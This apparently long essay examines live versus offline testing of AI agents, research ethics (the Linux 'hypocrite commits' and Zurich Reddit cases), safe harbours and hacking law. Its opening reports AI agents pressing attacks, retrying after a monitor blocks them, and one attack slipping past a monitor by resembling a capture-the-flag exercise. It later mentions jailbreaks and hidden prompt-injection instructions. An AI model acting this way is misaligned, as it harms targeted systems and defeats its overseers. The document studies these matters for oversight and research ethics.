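The argument for live testing is that a simulation cannot measure how often agents in real use meet impossible tasks with a way out, or how often they mistake a real environment for a fake one. Building better fixtures may not be enough, because models are also getting better at noticing flaws in them. Anthropic expects that models' actions may at some point become too sophisticated to simulate realistically.

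This is a good argument for observing live systems, but a weaker one for staging attacks on them. In a staged live test, the testers still choose the task, so they do not learn how often it comes up in real use. The model may also recognise that the task is staged, even if the website is real. If the model fails, someone outside the test suffers the consequences, and measuring how often a rare failure happens would take thousands of attempts. Owners have other ways to learn about real conditions.

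Testers can replay records of real work, with permission from the people whose data they contain. The model receives the history from a record and chooses its next action, which the tester logs without carrying it out. If the replay stops there, nobody has to simulate a reply. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, in a simulation for Astra's safety tests. A company can more easily give permission for its own work than for its customers'.

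Replays have their own bias because the history contains an earlier model's decisions. When Anthropic restarted Opus 5 from Mythos 5's transcript, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, but it almost never declined when restarted from the research model's transcript. Records also contain only situations that have already happened.

Staged release exposes a model to new situations while few people depend on it. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before wider internal use of that earlier model, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute argues that testing before release is a necessary first step, but that control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

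A first stage without observed failures is still limited evidence, because its users may be the developer's own staff and may give the model quite different tasks from those the public would give it.

Owners continue monitoring after release, and they can test a monitor offline more easily than a model, because a monitor that reads a real transcript gets the same evidence it would have had at the time. Anthropic ran the monitor from Claude Code, its coding product, on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The monitor would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

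A transcript cannot show what happens after a block, so the researchers returned to resampling. In a small number of trials, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The research model rarely tried again, but the monitor would have let most of its attack through. Anthropic thinks the monitor may have allowed it because it looked like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which the monitor had instructions not to block.

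## The Linux kernel study and tests on people who had not agreed

One argument for live testing is that people behave differently when they know about a test. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, security researchers at the University of Minnesota, acted on that argument in August 2020. They sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers who review changes to Linux, many of them volunteers, to see whether review would catch it. No language model took part, but these maintainers, like the one an AI agent approached in 2026, had not agreed to the test.

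### What Wu and Lu sent

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. Anyone may propose a change, called a patch, by emailing it to the maintainers of the relevant code, who apply it if they think it is sound. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu asked whether an attacker could abuse this process by submitting "hypocrite commits", small patches that fix a minor fault while creating a serious one.

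After the abstract drew criticism, Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, described the procedure:

1. Find three real but minor bugs whose repair could accidentally create a vulnerability.
2. Write a flawed patch and a correct patch for each.
3. Email the flawed patch to the maintainers from an anonymous account.
4. If a maintainer replies that it looks good, point out the flaw at once, ask them not to apply the patch, and supply the correct one.

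Each patch changed fewer than five lines, to save the maintainers time. Wu and Lu said that the flawed patches never left the email exchanges, that the maintainers had confirmed they would not use them, and that no Linux user was affected.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper and later investigated it. The conference's committee counted five patches from two anonymous addresses (IEEE S&P, 2021). One was unrelated to the study, and the researchers had sent it from one of those addresses by accident. Another was valid, and the maintainers accepted it into the kernel. The other three were flawed, and the maintainers rejected them for various reasons, not necessarily because of the flaws. The committee found the paper's description of these events ambiguous and in places misleading.

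The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches in the study, one of them valid. It also says that none of them got past review, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's finding that the valid one went into the kernel.

### An ethics review after the experiment

Four reviewers had rated the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, and nobody followed it up. In November 2020 Lu posted the abstract on Twitter, and other researchers objected. In a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two colleagues asked the conference to reconsider. They saw no sign that an ethics board had approved the experiment, and warned that it could lead open-source developers to stop trusting academics.

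Wu and Lu had not consulted their university's institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people, because they did not think the study was human research. They now applied, arguing that they had studied a process, not individuals, and had collected no personal information. The board agreed that the study was not human research.

The argument has some basis in American federal rules, which define a human subject as a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains information. However, each result in this study was one maintainer's judgement of one patch, so the process was hard to separate from the person. The conference's committee never agreed on whether the study counted as human research, but it concluded that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. The committee also concluded that it had been wrong to ask for a ruling after accepting the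 paper, because researchers should get one before they start.

The board's ruling meant only that the study fell outside its jurisdiction, so the board had no reason to weigh the harms against the benefits.

### The ban and the re-review

On 6 April 2021 the same research group sent the maintainers five more patches, from a separate project on finding bugs. The university says the patches were sent in good faith but concedes that they were of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, suspected that they were another experiment. He banned contributions from the entire university and called for a review of all its earlier contributions.

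On 24 April, Lu, Wu and a third colleague apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, 2021). They admitted that they should have found a way to get permission. They had not asked because the maintainers "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". Kroah-Hartman answered that there was nothing more to discuss until the university had taken the steps requested by the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports the kernel's development. The conference was preparing a vote on whether to retract the paper when the researchers withdrew it.

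The foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported on 5 May. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* (2021) summarises its check of 435 past changes from the university:

| Finding | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by a later change | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
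| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

The board found that the researchers had broken several documented rules, including the one against submitting patches under a false identity. It asked the university to have an experienced developer check future patches before anyone sent them, and warned of a "chilly reception" until that happened. It also planned to write guidance for researchers.

Some kernel developers also thought the reaction had gone too far. Machek (2021) pointed out that the university had deceived nobody in 2021, yet on 29 April Kroah-Hartman was still describing its changes as submitted in bad faith. Machek asked whether the community also owed an apology. When the university apologised again, Cook (2021), who had sent out the board's report, thanked the group for its earlier bug fixes and welcomed plans for mentoring.

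### What could have been learned without deceiving anyone

Wu and Lu concluded that an attack of this kind was practical. The advisory board concluded from the same patches that review works, because the maintainers had caught or ignored every flawed one. Three patches are too few to support either conclusion, as Jones, who writes about software engineering research, also observed. If maintainers approve none of three independent flawed patches, the 95% upper bound on the share they would approve is still 63%. Had they approved all three, the 95% lower bound would have been 37%. Ignoring a patch also doesn't show that the maintainers noticed its flaw.

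The board's check of old changes is better evidence about review than the three test patches. Of the 435 changes, 64 (about 15%) were wrong when maintainers accepted them, including 39 that still needed fixing and 25 that had already been fixed. Many of these were probably not security flaws, and one university's patches may not be typical. But the 64 changes came from contributors with no wish to deceive, passed ordinary review, and could be found without an experiment.

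Most of Wu and Lu's own paper was offline research of this sort. They collected 138 known vulnerabilities that small patches had introduced into Linux by mistake, and studied why review had missed them. They also compared flawed patches that maintainers had blocked with flawed patches that had got through between January 2015 and August 2020. For one serious type of memory error they calculated

catch rate = blocked / (blocked + merged).

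The catch rate was 56.6% for a comparison group but only 19.4% for errors that depended on several parts of the program running at once. Wu and Lu call these figures upper bounds, since some merged errors remain undiscovered. The figures are upper bounds only if Wu and Lu found every blocked patch, and a maintainer who rejects a patch for clumsy style may block an error without leaving a record. These patches also contained honest mistakes, whereas an attacker would choose where to put an error and how to disguise it. Still, even without the live experiment, the figures show where review is weakest and support the paper's main recommendation, better tools for testing patches.

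The conference's committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative, with much less potential for harm. For example, 20 experienced reviewers could each check 30 patches, six of them flawed. That would give 120 judgements of flawed patches and 480 of sound ones, so the researchers could also measure how often reviewers reject sound patches.

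Volunteers who know they are in a study will probably read more carefully than usual. If they still miss a type of flaw, tired reviewers will probably miss it too. But if they catch nearly everything, the result is weak evidence of how well a maintainer would do when working through a backlog in the evening.

The only thing that required unsuspecting maintainers was finding out how often they miss a deliberate flaw in a stranger's patch during ordinary work. Measuring that rate to within ten percentage points would take roughly 100 patches. Wu and Lu sent only a few, which kept the burden on maintainers small but was not enough to measure the rate. A large enough study would have taken about 30 times as much of the maintainers' time.

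### Whether the defence holds

Wu and Lu's first defence was that they never meant the flaws to enter the kernel. Nobody has shown otherwise, and none of the flaws did enter it. But the safeguard depended on the researchers seeing a reply and objecting before anyone applied the patch, and a maintainer could have applied a patch without replying first. Like an instruction to an agent, the safeguard was a written limit with nothing to enforce it. The study's valid patch did enter the kernel, so the safeguard did not keep out everything the researchers submitted.

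Linderud and Torres-Arias also warned that automated systems, which copy changes from one version of Linux to others, may copy a flawed change without the later correction. The delay before a change was merged protected users from this only if the researchers always acted in time.

Good intentions towards users do not answer the maintainers' complaint. Wu and Lu admitted that the study had wasted maintainers' time and apologised for it. Reading a five-line patch may take only minutes, but the maintainers lost more time later, when they no longer knew which of the university's changes they could trust. In a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a reader notes that the advisory board thanked 85 developers for re-reviewing those changes. At an invented average of five hours each, that would be 425 hours of work.

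The three emails were only partly responsible for all of this. The poor patches of April 2021 prompted the review, and Kroah-Hartman decided how wide it should be. The review also found 39 changes that needed fixing. Still, loss of trust is a predictable result of sending false patches under false names, and the researchers had not included it in their plan.

The researchers' second defence was that exposing a weakness in such widely used software served the public interest. The weakness matters, but Linux developers told them they already knew that patches could introduce bugs, accidentally or on purpose. The conference's reviewers had credited the paper with new insights into why such flaws are hard to spot, but those insights came mostly from the past cases. The committee eventually decided that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims, so the public gained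 little from the part that involved deception.

### The Menlo Report and the rules on deception

The conference judged the study against the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American rules on research with human subjects, to research on information systems, where an experiment on a machine can affect people whom the researchers never meet. It has four principles:

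- **Respect for persons.** People should decide for themselves whether to take part, and researchers should consider those whom a study affects without studying them.
- **Beneficence.** Researchers should identify probable harms, reduce them, and weigh what remains against the benefits.
- **Justice.** The burdens and benefits should fall fairly, and researchers should not choose people merely because they are easy to reach.
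- **Respect for law and public interest.** Researchers should obey the law, be open about their methods and answer for the consequences.

The committee found failures under the first two. It had no doubt that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected, whether or not they were formally its subjects, and it thought a simulated project would have done less harm. The study also raises a question of justice, because the burden fell on a community that Wu and Lu described as understaffed and made up mainly of volunteers.

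Deception in research can still be acceptable in some cases. Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers about the purpose of an experiment because knowing it would change the result. René Mayrhofer, one of the letter's four signatories, wrote on LWN that researchers may go without informed consent only in very limited cases, where asking for it would defeat research of overriding public interest, and only under close independent oversight.

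American federal rules let an ethics board waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and does not harm the rights or welfare of its subjects. If the study uses identifiable private information, the researchers must also need it in identifiable form. Where appropriate, they should debrief subjects by telling them afterwards what happened. The Linux researchers never obtained a waiver, because their board had ruled that the study was not human research.

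### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich consulted an ethics committee before their experiment but still ran into similar trouble. The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used language models to write more than 1,700 comments, which they posted from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment on 26 April 2025.

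The researchers compared three kinds of comment. The first was based only on the post. The second was tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model guessed from their earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Some accounts claimed experiences that a language model cannot have. One posed as a rape survivor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

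The researchers reported in their draft that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because nobody had randomly assigned posts to human and machine writers, and forum commenters vary widely in effort and skill. The researchers also reported that no user had said they suspected a machine had written the comments. Only a test on unsuspecting people could produce that finding, but some users may have suspected without saying so.

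Much of the rest could have been learned in other ways. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already studied persuasion by copying posts from the same forum and having human raters compare the models' arguments with those of real users. Nobody on the forum received a machine's reply. Raters cannot show whether the original poster would have changed her mind, but researchers can test whether arguments change people's minds by recruiting volunteers to discuss their own opinions. This can work even if the researchers tell the volunteers only afterwards which arguments came from a machine.

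The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers informed no participants beforehand and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed machine-written comments. They added the personal tailoring without going back to the committee. They argued that the subject's importance justified breaking the rules, and said that one of them had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

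Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands. The university at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, and the researchers decided not to publish. Both studies tested people who had not agreed to take part, and neither appeared in a journal or at a conference.

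The American conditions did not bind researchers in Switzerland, but they allow a comparison of the two studies.

| Condition | Linux study | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review before the start | Not met; the board ruled afterwards, on too little detail | Partly met; the researchers departed from the advice and changed the design |
| No more than minimal risk | Doubtful; users were safe only if the researchers objected in time | Doubtful; false personal stories on painful subjects |
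| Impossible without deception | True only of maintainers' everyday miss rate, which three patches could not measure | True of whether unsuspecting users notice a machine, but not of persuasion in general |
| Rights and welfare protected | Not met; false identities and wasted time | Not met; covert profiling of individuals |
| Debriefing | Partly met; maintainers heard about the flaws, but the committee found no proper debriefing | Late; most users learned of it from the moderators |

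*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) lists the Linux case among the incidents that increased interest in research ethics at security conferences. IEEE S&P set up an ethics committee for its 2022 conference. The committee could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if a university board had approved the work.

### Tests that the leaders know about

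A serious argument for unannounced tests is that an organisation that knows when a test is coming can prepare for it, and the result will then reflect its best behaviour. Giacomo Tesio, replying to the apology on the kernel mailing list, called the study "not just ethical, but noble and brave". He hoped for more such experiments without warning to anyone, because he thought those in charge would otherwise prevent embarrassing discoveries. Willy Tarreau, another participant on the list, answered that everyone already knew the kernel needed more reviewers, and that people with time to set traps could have helped review.

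Tarreau is right about this study, but some failures appear only when nobody expects a test. Many companies send their staff simulated phishing emails to see who clicks, and a warning just beforehand would spoil the result. A reader on LWN used this example to defend the researchers. Another replied that a senior manager will have approved such an exercise, and that employees have probably accepted it in their terms of employment. Although the staff do not know about the test, someone responsible for them does, and can limit it, stop it and answer for it.

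Lu worried about forewarning the maintainers, but the researchers could still have asked a few senior developers who would not be reviewing the patches for permission. Tesio fears that leaders will protect themselves, which is a reason to involve someone independent, such as a member of an ethics board, to make sure the leaders do not warn the reviewers or suppress the result.

The analogy with a company is imperfect because volunteers have no employment contract and a senior developer cannot consent for them. A project could instead announce that test patches might arrive at any time over the next year and let each maintainer opt out. A trusted developer would keep a list of the test patches, and software would block anything on it from being merged, so safety would no longer depend on a researcher answering an email in time.

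Maintainers would know that some patches might be tests, but not which ones. They might be more careful for a while, but probably not for a year. Wu and Lu report that Linux developers receive more than 400 bug reports a day by email, so 100 test messages over a year would be fewer than one for every thousand reports. The estimate would leave out the maintainers who declined to take part, who may be the busiest and most likely to miss a flaw.

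Advance consent is harder to arrange on a public forum. The moderators of r/changemyview could have posted a notice and allowed machine-written comments for a trial period. But the researchers would still have had to ask each user before guessing her ethnicity and politics from her old posts, because the moderators could not consent to that for her.

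## Who can permit a test on a live system

Wu and Lu could have asked a few senior kernel developers before sending their patches. It is often harder to know whom to ask about testing a commercial AI product, because one company may run the chatbot, another the model behind it and a third the computers. Companies also can't negotiate separately with every researcher who wants to test their products, so some publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who test within stated rules.

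HackerOne runs a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems, often for a reward (a bug bounty). It introduced a standard safe harbour for ordinary software in 2022. On 20 January 2026, it launched a second one, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, because AI testing often doesn't fit rules meant for conventional security flaws (HackerOne, 2026).

### What an adopting company promises

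Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts the safe harbour treats good-faith AI research as authorised and makes three promises:

- It exempts the research, on a limited basis, from any terms of service or usage rules that would get in the way.
- It will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections on the system in scope.
- If someone else sues, it will help to make known, on request, that the research was in good faith.

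Good-faith research here means looking for a flaw, a vulnerability or an "unintended outcome" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make the system or its users safer. Researchers may fall outside the definition if they refuse to hand over findings without payment, cause needless damage, take sensitive data or copy the system to build a competitor.

The words "unintended outcome" widen the protection considerably. Searching for cases where a meeting assistant invents a deadline would qualify, even though such errors are not security flaws in the usual sense. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies and researchers, also lists attempts to bypass a model's safety training.

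HackerOne's safe harbour for AI binds only companies that have opted in to it, though new programmes get the older safe harbour by default. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't show that Anthropic has opted in. Opting in doesn't add systems to a programme's scope, so if a company's list of systems leaves out its voice assistant, the AI safe harbour doesn't cover tests of it.

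It also covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, because a company can give up its own right to sue but not the rights of its suppliers or customers.

Even within these limits, a researcher may not know whether she is protected. The promise covers research that she reports while the programme is active, but she may find nothing to report, or the programme may close halfway through her study. HackerOne's guide says a company may not withdraw protection retroactively, but that helps only if she was already protected. The guide also says the company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice, but nobody has the job of settling the dispute.

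### What AI developers allow

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None of the seven offered researchers comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Some had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Their usage policies still prohibited jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

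Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost access to their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one artist's account without explanation after he had shown that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't tell how common suspensions were. They acknowledge that they heard only from people who had gone ahead with such research, not from those the rules had deterred.

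"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, with an independent review of access requests and an appeal against suspensions. HackerOne's statement closely resembles the first proposal but has no equivalent of the second. An exemption from the terms of service removes one reason for suspending an account, but an automated abuse filter may not recognise exempt accounts. If the filter closes an account after 50 probes, a search with a budget of 1,000 ends there, even if the company has promised not to sue.

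OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. OpenAI also invites reports of security flaws through a bug bounty. It chooses the testers for much of its other outside testing. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that members of OpenAI's red-team network apply to join and work on tests that the company commissions, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which opened in October 2025, pays for attacks that make a product leak data or act against its user, but not for jailbreaks.

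Anthropic's disclosure policy, according to CyberScoop, allows researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. They must also notify the company before publishing, which Anthropic says is only to coordinate timing. This limit on testing makes sense for a single security bug, but it makes a failure rate hard to measure, since that can take hundreds of probes. A researcher who needs that many should ask for specific permission.

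### Access without authorisation in American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information by doing so. Courts have applied it to practically any computer connected to the internet. Violators can be prosecuted. Victims can also sue, generally if the damage or loss is at least $5,000.

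For years, courts disagreed about whether someone with a valid login could violate the Act by breaking the rules of use. In *Van Buren*, a police officer had used his own login to look up information in a police database, intending to sell it. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 3 June 2021 that he had not exceeded his authorised access. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from areas of the computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files, folders or databases. Justice Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". The officer was entitled to use the database, so his gate was up and his motive made no difference.

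ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that Barrett did not settle what counts as a gate, although Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime law, had urged the Court to require a technical barrier. A password that locks a researcher out is clearly a closed gate, but it is less clear that one sentence in the terms of service has the same effect.

The US Department of Justice has since narrowed what it will prosecute. Under *9-48.000*, the May 2022 section of its manual that deals with the Act, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research. They also may not treat a breach of a public website's terms of service as a crime by itself. A charge of exceeding authorised access normally requires that code or configuration separate the forbidden area from the permitted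 one.

This policy guides prosecutors but does not grant immunity. It gives defendants no right they can enforce in court, and it could change at any time. A company can still sue, and states can still use their own hacking laws, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022). Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* also notes that the policy does not affect civil liability.

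The policy is also about security flaws. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Stealing a password from a chatbot's server to demonstrate a weakness is plainly security research, but showing that the chatbot gives worse advice to women may not be.

Under the Justice Department's policy, a researcher who has received and understood a clear written order from the owner to stop no longer has authorisation. In a civil case in 2024, however, a federal court in California held that a cease-and-desist letter alone could not withdraw permission to visit a public website with no technical barriers (ZwillGen, *Federal Court Rules Cease-and-Desist Letter Insufficient to Revoke Authorization for CFAA Claim*, 2024). A researcher who receives such a letter would be unwise to rely on that ruling.

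### When a prompt might count as hacking

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) decades before prompt attacks existed. In 2024, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, applied it to the main kinds of prompt attack. They distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker types into the system, from indirect prompt injection, the kind that AgentDojo simulates.

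| Attack | Does it violate the Act? |
|---|---|
| Direct, extracts information, attacker has no right to use the system | Almost certainly |
| Direct, extracts information, attacker has a valid account | Unclear |
| Direct, disrupts or corrupts the system for other users | Probably, if the attacker intended the damage |
| Indirect, extracts information | Less likely, because another user unknowingly triggers the access |
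| Indirect, damages the system | Unclear, partly for the same reason |

Most researchers fit the second row: they have a valid account on a public chatbot. Suppose one of them gets the chatbot to recite private data from its training. In some passages of *Van Buren*, exceeding authorised access seems to mean entering another part of the computer, and the researcher has only typed into the input box. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who tricks someone behind a closed door into revealing a secret. In other passages, obtaining information stored somewhere off limits seems to be enough, however she does it. On that reading, she may have violated the Act.

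*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, also from 2024, takes the narrower view. Prompting a model to produce something its developer wanted to block does not involve bypassing a code restriction or faking a password, so the paper considers it a stretch to call this hacking. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts.

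The narrower view is more convincing for a jailbreak that only makes a model write forbidden text, because the text did not come from a file that was closed to the user. It is less convincing for an agent with tools. If a prompt makes an agent open another customer's database record, the information comes from the kind of place the Court had in mind. The Justice Department gives the similar example of a user who may access only her own account on a web service but gets into someone else's.

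Good intentions are not a defence in any of these cases, because the intent that matters under the Act is the intent to access the system. Albert and colleagues conclude that a well-meaning attacker without authorisation is as liable as any other. Obtaining authorisation beforehand avoids this liability.

The law can also apply to a tester whose agent attacks the wrong target. After the incidents of July 2026, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) warned that a company could be liable if it deliberately disabled a model's safety guardrails and left the model connected to outside networks. The relevant provision covers reckless damage, but the access itself must be intentional, and the developers did not intend their agents to enter strangers' systems. A court would have to decide whether an agent's deliberate break-in counts as intentional access by its operator.

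In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to seek access to a program or data while knowing the access is unauthorised. Access is authorised if the person is entitled to control it or has consent from someone who is. Another offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, including reckless ones. As enacted, the Act has no defence for good-faith research, so a British tester also needs permission first.

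### One chatbot and four companies

A hypothetical bicycle shop has a chatbot on its website that answers questions and books repairs. A model developer supplies the language model, a cloud company runs the chatbot on its servers, and a booking service stores the appointments. The shop owns the chatbot but can't authorise every test of it.

| Test | Who must permit it |
|---|---|
| Check for wrong answers about prices and returns | The shop |
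| Try to make the model produce content that its developer forbids | The shop and the model developer |
| Try to read or change another customer's booking | The shop and the booking service |
| Hide an instruction in a booking note for the chatbot to read | The shop, the booking service and, if its terms forbid such attacks, the model developer |
| Try to get from the chatbot into the server that runs it | The shop and the cloud company |
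| Send enough requests to see whether the service slows down | All four companies |

Some of these permissions may already exist. For instance, the cloud company might publish a list of tests that its customers can run without asking. If a test would expose a real customer's booking or send her a false message, the tester also needs that customer's consent. It is much easier to invent two customers and check whether one can read the other's booking.

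The model developer's permission is easy to overlook because the researcher may have no contract with that company. The shop does have one, and the developer sees all the chatbot's traffic under the shop's account. If the developer mistakes a thousand hostile prompts for abuse and suspends the account, every customer loses the chatbot. The shop should get the developer's agreement before it invites anyone to attack the chatbot.

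Suppose the shop adopts HackerOne's AI safe harbour. The shop controls the chatbot's instructions and the tools it can use, so it can promise not to sue over tests of those. For full protection, the researcher would need similar promises from the three companies that control the model, the servers and the booking service. If half of all companies had made such a promise, and each had decided independently, one in 16 products built this way would be fully covered.

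An authorised search can still have side effects. If it sends 400 probes to a bicycle repair shop's booking assistant and one in 20 creates a real booking, it fills 20 repair slots. A shop that repairs ten bicycles a day would lose two days' work. The search should use a separate test calendar, which only the shop and the booking service can set up.

### What a customer can do

A researcher with only a customer account can still learn a good deal. She can ask the chatbot whatever a customer might reasonably ask, book and cancel a repair she really needs, record any wrong answers and report them to the shop. According to a legal guide by Park and Albert, quoted in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), she does not violate the CFAA if everything she accesses is public or available with credentials issued to her. The shop could still claim she had broken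 its terms, for example if they prohibit automated use and she runs her questions through a program.

Asking the chatbot once to ignore its instructions will probably do no harm, but the legal status of doing so is uncertain and the shop may close her account. She should ask the shop for permission first, and describe what she wants to try, how many probes she will send and when she will stop.

Without permission, she should not try to open other people's bookings, send requests in bulk or leave hidden instructions where the chatbot may read them while serving someone else. If the chatbot shows her another customer's booking by accident, Longpre and colleagues would require her to stop testing at once, report the problem and delete any copies of the data. Repeating the question would give a better estimate of the failure rate, but each further failure would expose another customer's booking.

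### Live tests under European law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests on the live systems that support their critical functions. The testers study the attackers most likely to target the firm and imitate their methods, without most of the staff knowing about the test.

Under Article 26, financial authorities decide which firms must be tested, normally at least every three years, and approve the scope. If the scope includes a supplier's systems, the firm must secure the supplier's participation and remains responsible for the whole test. Suppliers can take part in a joint test for several firms when separate tests might disrupt their other customers. Article 27 requires testers to have suitable expertise, independent assurance of how they manage risks, and insurance that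 covers misconduct and negligence.

The employees who defend the systems are not told about the test, as in a simulated phishing exercise, but a small control team inside the firm knows about it and can stop it. The same arrangement could work for an AI agent that handles payments at a bank.

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act cover trials in which developers test a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, on real people before it goes on sale. These articles apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The developer must submit a test plan to the national supervisory authority and get its approval. Where national law allows it, the developer may treat no reply within 30 days as approval. A trial can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it once by up to six more.

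Participants must consent to the trial even if the authority has approved it. Article 61 requires the developer to tell them the trial's purpose and length, that they can leave at any time without giving a reason, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. Law enforcement trials don't need consent if asking for it would make the trial impossible, but they must not harm the participants, and the developer must delete the participants' personal data afterwards.

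Neither set of rules helps a researcher who wants to test someone else's product on her own initiative. The rules would not normally cover the bicycle shop either, since it is not a financial firm and its chatbot is not a high-risk system. For most chatbots, permission has to come from the companies that run them.

### Why evidence does not amount to permission

Suppose a researcher builds a copy of the shop's chatbot at home, using the same model and a simulated calendar. She finds a request that makes the copy read out another customer's booking. This is evidence about her copy, but the real chatbot might behave differently, for example because the booking service checks who is asking.

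More experiments could make the tester more confident that the real chatbot has the same flaw, but they would not give her the right to attack it, because the bookings belong to the customers and the servers belong to the companies.

Stronger evidence may make a live test harder to justify. Let p be the probability that the real chatbot has the flaw, and L the harm if a test exposes a customer's data. The expected harm of the test is pL, which grows with p. When p is above one half, the tester expects to find the flaw, and the chance that the test will prove her wrong is 1 − p, which shrinks as p grows. At p = 0.6, that chance is 40%. At p = 0.99, it is 1%, the test will almost certainly expose a customer's data, and she already has enough evidence to report the flaw.

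Leaving the decision to the owner is also practical, because the owner knows what else is connected to the chatbot and can provide test accounts or stop the test. An outside researcher has to guess what else is connected. Suppose ten researchers discover the same flaw, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a live test would be harmless. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. An owner can misjudge a test too, but then the risk comes from one decision instead of ten.

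### When owners refuse

Owners have reasons unrelated to safety for refusing a test, which may embarrass them or reveal a fault that is expensive to repair. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. If companies have an absolute right to refuse tests, those with the most to hide will probably refuse most often.

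This is a good reason to give someone besides the owner the power to authorise tests, and lawmakers have done so in some cases. Some banks, for example, must undergo threat-led penetration tests. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance or investigate serious risks, and can appoint independent experts to do it. Offline findings can help persuade an authority to use its powers, but they don't replace its permission.

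Regulators can permit some tests on live systems, but they have limited staff and will not investigate every small business. They also lack the power to order tests of many products.

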